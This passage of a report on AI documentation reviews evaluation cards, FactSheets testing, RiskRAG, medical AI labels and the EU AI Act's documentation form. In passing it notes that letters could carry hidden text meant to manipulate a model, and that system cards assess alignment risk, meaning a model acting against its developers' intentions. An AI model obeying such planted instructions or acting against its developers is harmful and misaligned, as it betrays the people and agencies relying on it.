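| Settings needed to repeat the test are missing | A list of the missing settings | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
| Scores for the same model differ | The size of the difference and the settings that varied | A warning in plain language |
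| How the test is scored | The type of measure, its lowest and highest values, and details of any AI judge | "Higher scores rank higher" |

The first row shows how rewording can change a fact. For most tests, the software checks for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum length of its answer. A record could include the exact prompt and still trigger the message about prompting because it lacked the maximum length. "Some settings needed to repeat this test are missing" would be more accurate and just as easy to read.

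The interviewees generally liked the tool, and one said it saved a lot of time. But the researchers recruited them through their own networks, seven of the 12 were in North America, and none took part as an ordinary member of the public. More systematic usability tests are still to come. The summary mode seems well suited to a policy adviser who already knows what a benchmark is, but may not suit someone who doesn't.

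### What the shared records revealed

Because every result has the same fields, the developers could also count what was missing. Their audit covered 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The check does not cover other details, such as hardware, so even a complete entry might not be enough to reproduce a score.

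Developers' own reports were the least complete. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark in the collection with results from both the developer and someone else, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the others contained 16.6% of them on average.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so most results had no independent check. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 sets. For example, three organisations gave OpenAI's GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the mathematics test MATH-500. A summary with only one of these scores would hide the disagreement.

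Some of the apparent disagreements may come from mistakes in matching names. When the researchers checked samples of 200, the software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of measures. It may therefore have compared scores from different tests.

The median benchmark in the audit had only 10.7% of the 28 recommended kinds of information, largely because the collection had descriptive cards for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card averaged 93% and the rest 11%. Some of the missing information, and some of the missing settings, may be in papers that the software had not processed.

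### The documents for one new model

Leading developers divide the facts about a new model among several documents. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity so that anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), is the short version for customers. The system card is much longer, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through it section by section. Software developers need practical details, and the software directory TrustList collects these in one entry, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

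| Source | Main facts about the release |
|---|---|
| System card | Training; tests for biological and cyber threats; an assessment of capabilities by METR, an outside evaluation group; safeguards; the safety of the model as an agent, including its resistance to hidden instructions; model welfare |
| Announcement | Notable achievements in testing; speed; price; who can use each version; a section on safety and alignment |
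| Developer details | Model name for use in code; how much text it can take in (1 million tokens) and produce (128,000 tokens); types of input and output; knowledge cutoff (June 2026); earliest retirement date (9 November 2027) |

This division works well for someone with a single task. A programmer who only needs the model's name doesn't have to open the system card. It works less well for a public agency that wants to use the model to answer letters. The agency needs the price, the retirement date and the test results on hidden instructions, because a letter could contain text meant to manipulate the model. It has to collect these facts from different places and work out for itself how they affect its decision.

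Anthropic also provides levels of detail between the announcement and the full report. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) has a table for each model that summarizes its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards and links to the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, opens with an executive summary. Anthropic's developer website lists system cards separately as "detailed documentation".

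A model can also have further documents, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which has its own version number and date and refers readers to the system cards for more about the model. Some views must also differ in precision for legal reasons, as the European Union's form does for different readers.

### Copies that drift apart

Every document that repeats a fact is another place where that fact can go out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists corrections on three dates in February. Anthropic changed one score from 70.7% to 70.6% and replaced the test name "OSWorld" with the more specific "OSWorld-Verified". The score change hardly matters, but anyone who copied the old name might compare the result with scores from a different version of the test.

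Facts can even be inconsistent within one document. IBM's product page for AI Factsheets opens with a notice that IBM no longer supports it as a stand-alone service, then describes stand-alone installation as an option. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards* gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the main text gives 12 and 101,955.

A shared record prevents this only in views that software keeps up to date. Exported PDFs and directory entries are copies. If Anthropic changed the price of Fable 5.2, for example, someone at TrustList would have to notice and update its directory entry. Each exported view should therefore include a date, the exact model version and a link to the current record.

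### Summaries that drop the caveat

Shortening a fact often removes its qualifications. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 avoids this in its executive summary, which describes the model's alignment risk (the risk that it acts against its developers' intentions) as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. "Very low alignment risk" would fit better in a table and still be true, but it wouldn't tell readers whether the risk was rising.

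One safeguard is to store the caveat with the fact and require every view to include both. In the hospital example, the software could block any view that shows "82%" without "41 of 50". *Evaluation Cards* similarly gives each benchmark's summary a fixed field for its main caveat. Somebody still has to choose which limitation matters most, and that may differ between a researcher and a regulator.

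*Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score for their documentation as proof of a good test, when it shows only that they filled in the fields. The tool therefore doesn't award grades or a pass mark.

### Defaults that hide detail

Most readers will probably see only the view that appears first. In *Evaluation Cards*, a reader who stays in the summary mode can learn that two scores are hard to compare but may not find out which settings differed. That may be enough for a quick briefing, but not for a regulator who must decide which score to rely on.

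Interactive features don't help readers who don't notice them. One of the experts who saw the mock-up of the interactive model card said the interaction was hard to discover. Crisan and colleagues concluded that the default display should encourage readers to question the model, so their working version showed results for sensitive groups automatically.

A view can also indicate what it leaves out. A label such as "Two settings missing: show details" takes little more room than a general warning, and the reader knows there is something to open. The most serious limits should be visible without a click. If the kidney model had missed most of the true cases among younger patients, that result would belong on the first screen for Carmen, the business owner and any young patient, even if the rest of their views were short.

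## Testing fact sheets with the people who use them

A FactSheet team can check that every field has an answer, but it needs readers to learn whether the answers are useful. In step 6 of IBM's method, the people who will use a finished FactSheet go through it with the team and criticise it.

### Carmen's second interview

Richards and colleagues advise teams to run this test separately for each role. For example, the team first agrees with Carmen, the model validator, on what the FactSheet is for, then asks her to imagine doing her work with it. Otherwise she might judge it as a document for customers and praise it for being short, even though it lacks details she needs to approve a model.

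The test has two parts of twelve questions each, and the first part is about content. Carmen goes through the FactSheet item by item and points out anything missing, unnecessary or confusing. The team asks her why, because readers often describe a need too vaguely for anyone to act on it. For example, she might ask for "more about the training data." If she explains that she wants to train a challenge model on the same data, Priya knows to record which rows she used for training and which for testing.

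Carmen then ranks all the information by importance, including anything she found missing. The ranking helps the team decide what to cut from a long FactSheet and what to put first in the version Carmen sees. If there is time, she also discusses her opinions with the larger group, since surprises can reveal confusion about who does what. For example, if the privacy section is empty, Priya and Carmen may each have assumed the other would run the tests.

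In the second part, about presentation, the team asks Carmen whether anything appears in a form she didn't expect, how she would show it instead, and whether the overall format suits her. She can draw her answer. Keeping the two parts separate helps because the team must go back to a producer for a missing fact, but may only need to move a fact that Carmen overlooked to a better place on the page.

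One reader per role is too few for a reliable test. If a gap would trouble three in ten validators, a test with one validator has a 30% chance of revealing it, while a test with five has an 83% chance. Missing a gap matters more at this stage than in the first interviews, because this is the last check before many people rely on the FactSheet.

### Four healthcare models in three months

The main evidence on the whole method comes from the healthcare organisation that tried it. Its staff worked on documentation for four models over three months. Piorkowski and colleagues interviewed 16 people, including one data scientist who worked on two models and was interviewed about each, for a total of 17 interviews. Six of the 16 were members of FactSheet teams, none with training in human-centred design, and the other ten were readers.

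| Model | Purpose | Team members interviewed | Readers interviewed | Team members' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Help investigators of fraud and waste in Medicaid (US public health insurance for people on low incomes) find relevant policy information | 2 | 7 | 39 |
| B | Predict the relative risk of death for a hospital stay | 3 | 3 | 33 |
| C | Identify possible complications of surgery | 1 | 0 | 24 |
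| D | Identify groups whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did | 1 | 0 | 6 to 8 |

Only models A and B had finished FactSheets, so the researchers interviewed no readers for the other two.

The published part of the template for model A has 25 fields in five sections: overview, intended use, data and model, performance, and usage considerations. The team discovered several of these fields by following the method, including regulatory requirements, the model's maturity, and the data and technology it needs to run. One field lists the conditions in which people should stop using the model. Operations engineers need this information, but IBM's catalogue template did not include it. The template for model A also separates the developers' test data from the data for external validation, which matters in medicine because a model can do well on one hospital's records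 and badly on another's.

Team members' opinions of the method were favourable but uneven. In all seven team interviews, they agreed that it helped make documentation more consistent. In five, they said it had helped them identify new documentation needs, but in only four that it had helped them create useful documentation, and in only two that it had helped them identify new readers.

The closest thing to a comparison is the case of the data scientist who skipped step 1 and had to rewrite his draft. He had modelled it on an example from IBM's website, and after his setback his colleagues decided to speak with potential readers first. The teams for the later models also started from a borrowed template, the one for model A, but did so successfully. Borrowing a template seems much safer when it comes from the same organisation and somebody there has already asked readers what they need.

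### High ratings and long lists of gaps

The ten readers rated their FactSheet on seven qualities, using a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

1. Completeness: it has all the information the reader requires.
2. Evidence: it supports its information well.
3. Vocabulary: it uses appropriate words.
4. Understandability: its content is easy to understand.
5. Layout: its structure is intuitive.
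6. Representation: it uses text, tables and figures where readers expect them.
7. Organisation: its information is easy to locate.

Ratings were high for all seven statements, and Piorkowski and colleagues call the overall quality excellent. They show the answers in a chart but give no averages. None of the statements covers whether the facts were correct, which most readers could not have judged anyway, so a clear, well-organised FactSheet with a wrong test score could have received top marks.

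The same readers also named what was missing.

| Reader | Model | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | A | Nothing |
| Product manager | A | How the model differs from competitors; deployments and customers; price; maturity; marketing materials and demonstrations |
| Regulatory specialist | A | How it differs from competitors; the process it replaces; costs and benefits; known risks and what the team did about them; a summary of its evaluation; how to interpret the scores |
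| Customer-facing employee | A | How it differs from competitors; business context; what the scores mean for the business; good and bad ranges |
| Business analyst | A | Good and bad ranges for the scores |
| Researcher | A | Sources, cleaning and limits of the data; training details; background of the domain experts; definitions of bias and explainability |
| Data scientist | A | Deployments; customer feedback; past evaluations; opportunities to improve the model |
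| Consultant | B | Nothing |
| Database administrator | B | Nothing |
| Customer-facing employee | B | An evaluation specific to the customer |

Only four kinds of information were on more than one reader's list: differences from competitors, existing deployments, how to interpret the scores, and which score ranges are good or bad. The researcher's requests did not overlap with anyone else's. Piorkowski and colleagues take this as further evidence that one form cannot suit everybody. The result fits that view, but most roles had only one participant, so it is hard to tell what the job requires from what that person happened to be interested in.

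Even when the template had a field for a topic, readers did not always get enough detail. Three readers wanted more about differences from competitors, which the FactSheets already covered. The researcher asked where the data came from and how the developers had cleaned it, although the template had a field for training data.

The interviewers asked about gaps only where a reader gave less than the top score, which helps explain how the ratings could be high when readers also reported gaps. Someone who chose "agree" for completeness, the second-highest of seven ratings, looks satisfied in the chart but could still list several missing facts. Readers who gave the top score throughout were never asked, so the table may understate the gaps. Only the first of the seven statements is about completeness, so the other six could be entirely true of a FactSheet that lacked something important.

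Readers were probably also comparing the FactSheet with what they had before. The researcher described asking one colleague after another for information, receiving an odd old spreadsheet, and finding that the person who knew about it had left the company. The regulatory specialist expected the FactSheet to let them prepare without holding three meetings with five or six people. The consultant copied a paragraph into a client's document and liked that the wording was already approved. Nine of the ten readers thought the FactSheet was better than their earlier documentation. The exception was the customer-facing reader for model B, who already knew that model's documents well.

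The list of gaps is much more useful to a FactSheet team than the scores. If the list includes "good and bad ranges for the scores," Priya and the business owner can add those ranges the same afternoon, but they couldn't work out what to do next from an average of 6.2 for completeness.

### What the healthcare study leaves open

Each team member spent between 6 and 24 hours on a single FactSheet, so the totals for the two finished FactSheets were higher than the 6 to 24 hours that Piorkowski and colleagues report in their short summary of the study. These hours include meetings and searching for facts, but not readers' time. Four of the six team members said it was difficult to schedule time with readers, the most frequently mentioned burden. Nobody measured how long the old way of documenting a model took, so the extra time the method requires is unknown.

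A more basic weakness of the study is that all three researchers had helped to invent the method. The 2024 revision reports the same results as the 2022 paper but adds that the participants worked in a different part of the researchers' company. People may well be kinder to a method when the colleagues who invented it ask them about it. The revision also acknowledges that the study relied on people's memories. The researchers had considered working alongside the teams, but thought this would cost too much and might change how the teams worked.

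There was also no comparison group. The organisation's old documentation was scattered and sometimes contradictory, so almost any single, well-linked document might have pleased its readers. If so, FactSheets would still be worth writing, but their readers' approval would not show that the seven steps work better than giving teams a sensible template and a deadline.

The researchers did not check whether readers rejected unsuitable models, caught errors or understood scores correctly. None of the ten readers was listed as a model validator, the role IBM uses to explain its method, and none came from outside the company. The study is good evidence that ordinary development teams can follow the method and that colleagues like the resulting fact sheets. It does not show whether the fact sheets help anyone make better decisions, which few experiments on any kind of AI documentation have tested.

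### Choosing between two models with RiskRAG

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) tested software that drafts the risk section of a model card. It found that only 14% of about 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face mentioned risks, and that 96% of those contained text identical to other cards. The software looks up the cards of similar models and records of real incidents, then uses a language model to turn the relevant passages into a list of risks. It links each risk to possible uses of the model being documented, suggests ways to reduce it, and prioritizes risks that have already caused harm.

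The researchers first asked 50 AI developers to compare these reports with the risk sections of existing cards. The developers had to write an email asking a manager to approve a chatbot for use in hiring. On a five-point scale, they rated RiskRAG's reports higher than the existing cards for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). About three-quarters preferred RiskRAG, but the developers overall did not find its reports significantly easier to understand or more relevant to the hiring task. The result for relevance is disappointing, because the purpose of linking risks to uses was to make them more relevant.

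The second study came closer to measuring decisions. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two models for a media company, once for describing photographs on web pages and once for writing broadcast subtitles. For each task, participants chose a model from short descriptions and explained why. They then read about a real incident, such as a model labelling a Black couple as gorillas, along with risk information about both models, and could change their choice. Each participant's risk information came from RiskRAG's reports for one task and from the risk sections of the original cards for the other.

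Three of the researchers scored the final explanations. They counted the risks and the ways of reducing them that each participant mentioned, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the participant weighed risks against benefits. With RiskRAG, developers scored significantly higher on all three measures, and designers scored significantly higher on the number of risks and the 1-to-5 rating. Media professionals also scored higher, but the difference was not significant.

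Some of this improvement may be copying, since a report that lists more risks gives readers more to mention. The software also sometimes gets risks wrong. For example, it warned that one model could create misleading images, but that model could only read images and produce text. Someone who repeated this warning could have scored higher unless the raters noticed the mistake. The overall rating is better evidence because it depended on how people argued as well as how much they listed.

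Participants' choices hardly differed between the two documents. Among developers, 82% changed their minds after reading with RiskRAG and 76% after reading the original cards, a difference of two people in a group of 38. Among designers the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of three people, and media professionals did not show the same pattern. Most participants changed their minds whichever document they read, perhaps because they read about the incident in both cases. Changing one's mind was also not a sign of a better decision, because the researchers had deliberately picked models so that none was clearly the best.

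Rao and colleagues also argue that RiskRAG made people more cautious. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading the risk information, and their confidence fell further with RiskRAG. But the extra fall was not statistically significant in any of the three groups, so the evidence for this claim is mostly participants' comments.

The impact assessment card of Bogucka and colleagues helped people write better emails about a system. That experiment and RiskRAG's are both valuable because they gave readers a task and scored the results. But three researchers worked on both projects, and each team was testing its own design, so an independent repeat of either experiment would be very useful.

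### Experiments with doctors and patients

Some newer experiments come from medicine. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 American doctors an imaginary case and an imaginary AI tool called MedAssist. They randomly varied whether the decision was about prescribing an antidepressant or referring the patient for an ADHD assessment, whether the tool recommended going ahead, and how much information the doctor received about the tool. They expected more information to increase doctors' confidence, but it made no significant difference to their confidence, to how much they thought the tool improved care, or to what they decided.

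This is a reason not to assume that more documentation is better, but it is weaker evidence about consumer-first documentation. The researchers wrote both descriptions of the tool themselves, so they tested the amount of information rather than how well it suited doctors' needs. Greater confidence is also not always a good result, since a fact sheet that revealed a serious weakness in MedAssist ought to make a doctor less confident in it. The sample may be unusual too, because the researchers invited 10,000 doctors and received 420 answers, which they collected in 2023 and early 2024, when many doctors had less experience of AI.

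Kim and colleagues contrast this result with their earlier study of patients, in which a slightly fuller description of an AI tool made them more comfortable with its use in their care. They suggest that overburdened doctors may have little attention left for extra information.

The choice of facts on a label does seem to matter to patients. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) reports two experiments with prototype labels for an AI device in cardiology. In one, a discrete choice experiment, participants chose between versions of the device so that researchers could estimate how much each fact influenced them. Four facts most increased trust and willingness to use the device: oversight by a health professional, approval by a regulator, high performance, and some added value from the AI. Participants cared less about whether the device had been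 validated on outside data.

Carmen would probably rank outside validation near the top, because a performance figure means much less if it comes only from the developer's own data. Patients were not necessarily wrong to pay less attention to validation, since they may expect a regulator or a doctor to check it for them. But if a team chose facts by how much they raised patients' trust, the label would help sell the device while leaving out one of the best reasons to doubt it.

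Patients may not read a label alone. Some participants in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025) expected their clinician to explain the label aloud, and some liked a screen about the device's limitations because it prompted them to ask questions. A realistic test would therefore include the conversation with the clinician.

Making a fact sheet easier to understand can lower trust in the AI. Bogucka and colleagues describe an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which people without AI expertise found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones, but the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Anyone who tests a fact sheet has to decide beforehand whether success means better understanding or more trust.

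### Testing with a known answer

Researchers can collect preferences, as the 2026 transparency survey and the interactive model card study did, more easily than evidence that a fact sheet improves decisions. To get that evidence, they need cases in which they already know the right decision.

They could, for example, prepare records for two versions of the hospital model that looks for undiagnosed kidney disease, one sound and one that misses most true cases among younger patients. Some validators would receive the hospital's usual documentation and others a FactSheet, and each would decide whether to approve the model. A good FactSheet should lead more validators to reject the flawed version without making them more likely to reject the sound one. The test needs the sound version because a document that merely frightened validators would also lead more of them to reject the flawed one.

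The main obstacle is finding enough validators. If half the validators caught the flaw with the usual documents and three-quarters caught it with the FactSheet, the researchers would need about 58 in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few organisations employ 116 model validators, so organisations would have to run the experiment together, or each validator would have to judge several models.

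A single FactSheet team can still borrow the idea for step 6. It could pick two or three older models whose later performance the organisation knows, including one that failed, and write FactSheets containing only what people knew at the time. Carmen would then decide which models to approve, provided she hadn't worked on any of them. If she approved the one that failed, the team could ask which facts had reassured her and look for the fact that should have led her to reject it.

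## The European Union's form with a column for each reader

The EU's AI Act determines which facts companies must give to whom when they offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. These companies therefore have less freedom than a FactSheet team, which can add a question to its template when it finds a gap. The official form for recording the facts, the Model Documentation Form, has three boxes beside each item, one for each kind of reader, and a cross in a box shows that the item is intended for that reader.

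The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form with a column for each of three readers. The first column is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The second is for the national authorities that supervise AI systems in each member state. The third is for downstream providers, companies that build another developer's model into their own AI systems.

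A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's rough test is whether training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and whether the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

### Two legal duties and one voluntary form

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to document these models for two audiences. Under Article 53(1)(a), they must keep technical documentation for the authorities, and Annex XI lists what it must contain. Under Article 53(1)(b), they must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, and Annex XII lists what to include. The form combines the two lists, so a developer can record everything in one place.

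Companies don't have to use the form, though the duties behind it are binding. Those that sign the Code commit to documenting all the information the form covers, but they may use another format. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and IBM. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency duties.

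Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

Downstream providers should receive their items without asking, though in practice some may have to ask, because the Code also has signatories publish contact details for requesting access. The AI Office has to submit a request that states a legal basis and a purpose and covers only what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, which they would mostly do when a high-risk system, such as one that assesses loan applications, runs on another company's model.

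Signatories must keep the documentation up to date and store old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. This would help anyone investigating a decision that an earlier version influenced.

### Which reader gets which items

The table shows the main items that readers either receive in full or don't receive at all.

| Recipients | Items |
|---|---|
| All three | Names of the developer and model; release dates; any general-purpose model it is based on; architecture; types of input and output; acceptable use policy; intended uses; kinds of system it can become part of; types and sources of data; how the developer cleaned and processed the data |
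| AI Office and national authorities | Proof of the model's authenticity; its design; the training process and the reasons for key choices; how the developer obtained and selected the data; the subjects, regions and languages in the data; measures to detect unsuitable sources and bias; energy used in training; computation needed to run the model |
| Downstream providers | How to integrate the model; the hardware and software it needs; the type of licence; the ways in which downstream providers can obtain it |

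Downstream providers also learn the maximum size of the model's inputs and outputs, which matters to anyone who wants it to read long contracts.

The form recommends a length for most written answers, from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process. These lengths add up to about 2,700 words for the AI Office and 1,100 for downstream providers.

Some of the form's wording is loose. For example, under "Intended uses", a developer may describe either what the model is for or what its terms prohibit. A developer who listed only the prohibitions would not have to state the model's purpose, which is the first question in IBM's catalogue template.

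### The same figure at different levels of detail

For four items on the form, the level of precision varies by reader. Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of words) over 70 days. The three readers would see the following.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
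| Parameters | 40 billion | 15–50 billion | 15–50 billion |
| Number of data points | 13 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | – |
| Training time | 70 days, or 90,000 days' work for one Nvidia H100 chip | 1–3 months | – |
| Computation for training | 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | – |

The AI Office gets at least two significant figures for everything except training time, where one is enough. National authorities get one significant figure for the data and only the order of magnitude for computation. The parameter ranges can be very wide. A model with 110 billion parameters falls in the same range as one with 490 billion.

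The Code does not explain individual crosses, but trade secrecy is the most likely reason the downstream column leaves out exact figures. A company that buys a model may also be developing one, and exact figures for parameters, data and computation would help it work out how its supplier built the model and roughly what it cost. The hospital's patients in the earlier example received a simpler view because it was easier to understand, but that can't be the reason here, since "15–50 billion" is no easier to read than "40 billion".

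Secrecy explains the middle column less well, because Article 78 of the Act requires both the AI Office and national authorities to keep the information confidential and secure. But exact figures are less likely to leak if fewer offices hold them, and national authorities have less use for them. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so it has to know whether a model is above the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. An order of magnitude may not be enough to tell, because 9 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold but rounds to 10²⁵.

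Exact figures also let the AI Office check the answers against each other. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴

This matches the figure in the table. If the developer had reported half as much computation, the AI Office would have reason to ask why. A national authority would probably not notice, because its rounded figures fit a wide range of totals.

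The form doesn't provide enough information to check many recent models this way. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule depends on that smaller number, but the form requires only the total. A developer would also pass the check if it understated its data and its computation by the same proportion.

### What a downstream company has to do without

Suppose Carmen, the model validator, works for a Portuguese bank that has bought a language model and built it into software for assessing loan applications. This makes the bank a downstream provider. The form gives her colleagues the information they need to connect the model, but Carmen has to decide whether the model is safe to use.

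She would want to know how much of the training data was in Portuguese and whether the developer looked for bias in it. The form has items for both, but only the authorities receive them. She would also want test results and a list of conditions in which the model performs poorly, but the form has no field for either. Their absence is surprising because the downstream documentation is meant to explain the model's capabilities and limitations.

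Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them and document the results for the AI Office, and the leading companies publish many of their results in system cards. The omission therefore matters most for smaller models, whose developers may publish very little.

Carmen can ask for more information than the form gives her. Signatories must provide, normally within 14 days, any additional information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. This could make up for much of what the form leaves out, but trade secrets remain protected, and Carmen has to know what to ask for.

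The downstream column also omits how much computation went into the original model, which the bank might need to know for legal reasons. A company that modifies a model becomes responsible for documenting its changes if the modification takes more than a third of that computation. In the example above, the limit would be about 10²⁴ operations. The Commission expects very few companies to reach this limit, but one that came close would have to ask for the figure or estimate it.

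The form also limits energy figures to the authorities, who can obtain the megawatt-hours used in training and the computation needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. A bank that wanted to choose the more energy-efficient of two models would have to get those figures elsewhere.

### Legal duties compared with readers' needs

The form's drafters began with the lists in the Act's annexes, while IBM's method begins with interviews of the people who will use the document. Starting from the law has advantages. Every downstream provider is entitled to the same basic facts, however little bargaining power it has, and a developer can't drop an item because no interviewee mentioned it. A regulator also needs some facts that a company would not volunteer.

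Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with feedback from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including small businesses, academics and civil society groups, according to The Decoder. The form first appeared in a March 2025 draft, the European Commission's *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Section* (2025), where each item was already marked with its intended readers.

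As with FactSheets, though, readers may notice gaps only when they try to use the form. The drafters could have asked a few small software companies to choose a model for a product using completed forms for two real models. The companies would probably have noticed within an afternoon that the test results were missing.

Readers may also need information that a model's developer wants to keep secret. The languages in the training data are directly relevant to Carmen's decision, and a general description of them would reveal much less to a competitor than an exact token count. A drafter who had spoken with her might have put a cross in the third column for this item.

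### A summary for the public

The Act also requires a document for a fourth audience. Under Article 53(1)(d), developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Open-source developers have to publish one too. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is an example.

The main readers of the public summary are people who want to know whether a developer has respected their interests. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, names copyright holders, privacy advocates and critical AI researchers. The summary and the form use the same categories for where data came from: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and other sources. If a developer obtained data from a third party and its public summary doesn't explain how it acquired the rights, it must do so in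 the part of the form meant for the authorities.

Orr argues that such laws reveal what is in a dataset but hide the practices, standards and reasons that shaped it. A photographer may learn that a developer crawled the web, but not why it kept some pictures and filtered out others, or whether hers were among them.

The form partly addresses this, because it covers how the developer selected its data and looked for unsuitable sources. But the developer gives that information to the authorities, and only when the AI Office asks. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their documentation but doesn't require it. A regulator can act on what it reads in confidence, but the photographer has to trust that the AI Office asked for the information.

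Many developers have not provided even the basic summary. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many had given little or no information about their training data.

### Whether anyone checks the answers

Developers fill in the form themselves, just as suppliers write their own FactSheets. In November 2026, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain joined two members of the European Parliament and several researchers in publishing an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026). They point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including claims about computation and test results.

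Since August 2026, the Commission has had the legal power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the letter's point is about capacity, and the power to inspect achieves little without enough people and computing resources. Repeating a developer's tests is much more work than arithmetic like the check above, which takes almost no effort.

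Downstream providers can help by reporting missing information. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened just before the new powers took effect. Under Article 89 of the Act, a complaint must give the facts, identify the relevant provision, and explain why the downstream provider thinks the developer infringed it.

Carmen's bank could easily complain about a missing integration guide, because Annex XII lists it. Complaining about missing test results would be harder, because the bank would have to show that it could not understand the model's limitations without them. It might also hesitate to accuse a supplier on which its loan software depends.

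### The duties in December 2026

The documentation duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office worked with developers informally, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models in wide use may still lack the required documents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It approached developers that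 had not published their training summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine. The open letter in November still urged the Commission to move from requests to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market.

The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its main changes concern other parts of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

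Two of these changes make the form's middle column less important for now. The rules for high-risk systems, which give national authorities their main reason to request a model's documentation, will not apply until 2027 or 2028. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* also explains that the AI Office alone now supervises a system when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model. National authorities will need their column most for cases like Carmen's, where a bank or hospital has built a high-risk system on somebody else's model.

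## Templates made for public buyers, citizens and clinicians

Unlike the EU's form, some templates are written mainly for one kind of reader. Local governments in the United States wrote a form for agencies that buy AI, the UK government designed a public record for citizens, and a team at Duke University made a one-page label for clinicians. US health regulators required software companies to supply a list of facts about predictive tools, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

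| Document | Main reader | Decision | Facts that serve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI FactSheet for local government | Public agency buying AI | Whether to buy the system, and on what terms | Purpose; test results; poor conditions; ways to monitor it and report problems |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Member of the public | Whether to question or challenge the use of a tool | Plain summary; contact details; human review; appeals |
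| Model Facts label | Clinician who sees a model's output | Whether to act on it for this patient | Directions; warnings; local performance |
| US rule on predictive tools | Clinical users of health record software | Whether a tool is fair, valid and safe enough to rely on | Intended use; risks; training data; validation; funding |

### A form for agencies that buy AI

Vendors hesitated when the city of San José, California, asked them for more information about privacy and data use. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, staff in other agencies had the same concerns, and about 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023. These agencies formed the GovAI Coalition, which published its AI FactSheet in March 2024 along with templates for agencies' own AI policies.

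Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, which credits IBM's project as its main inspiration, has 23 open questions. Seventeen are about the product, and six are about how the vendor manages bias, monitoring and accessibility.

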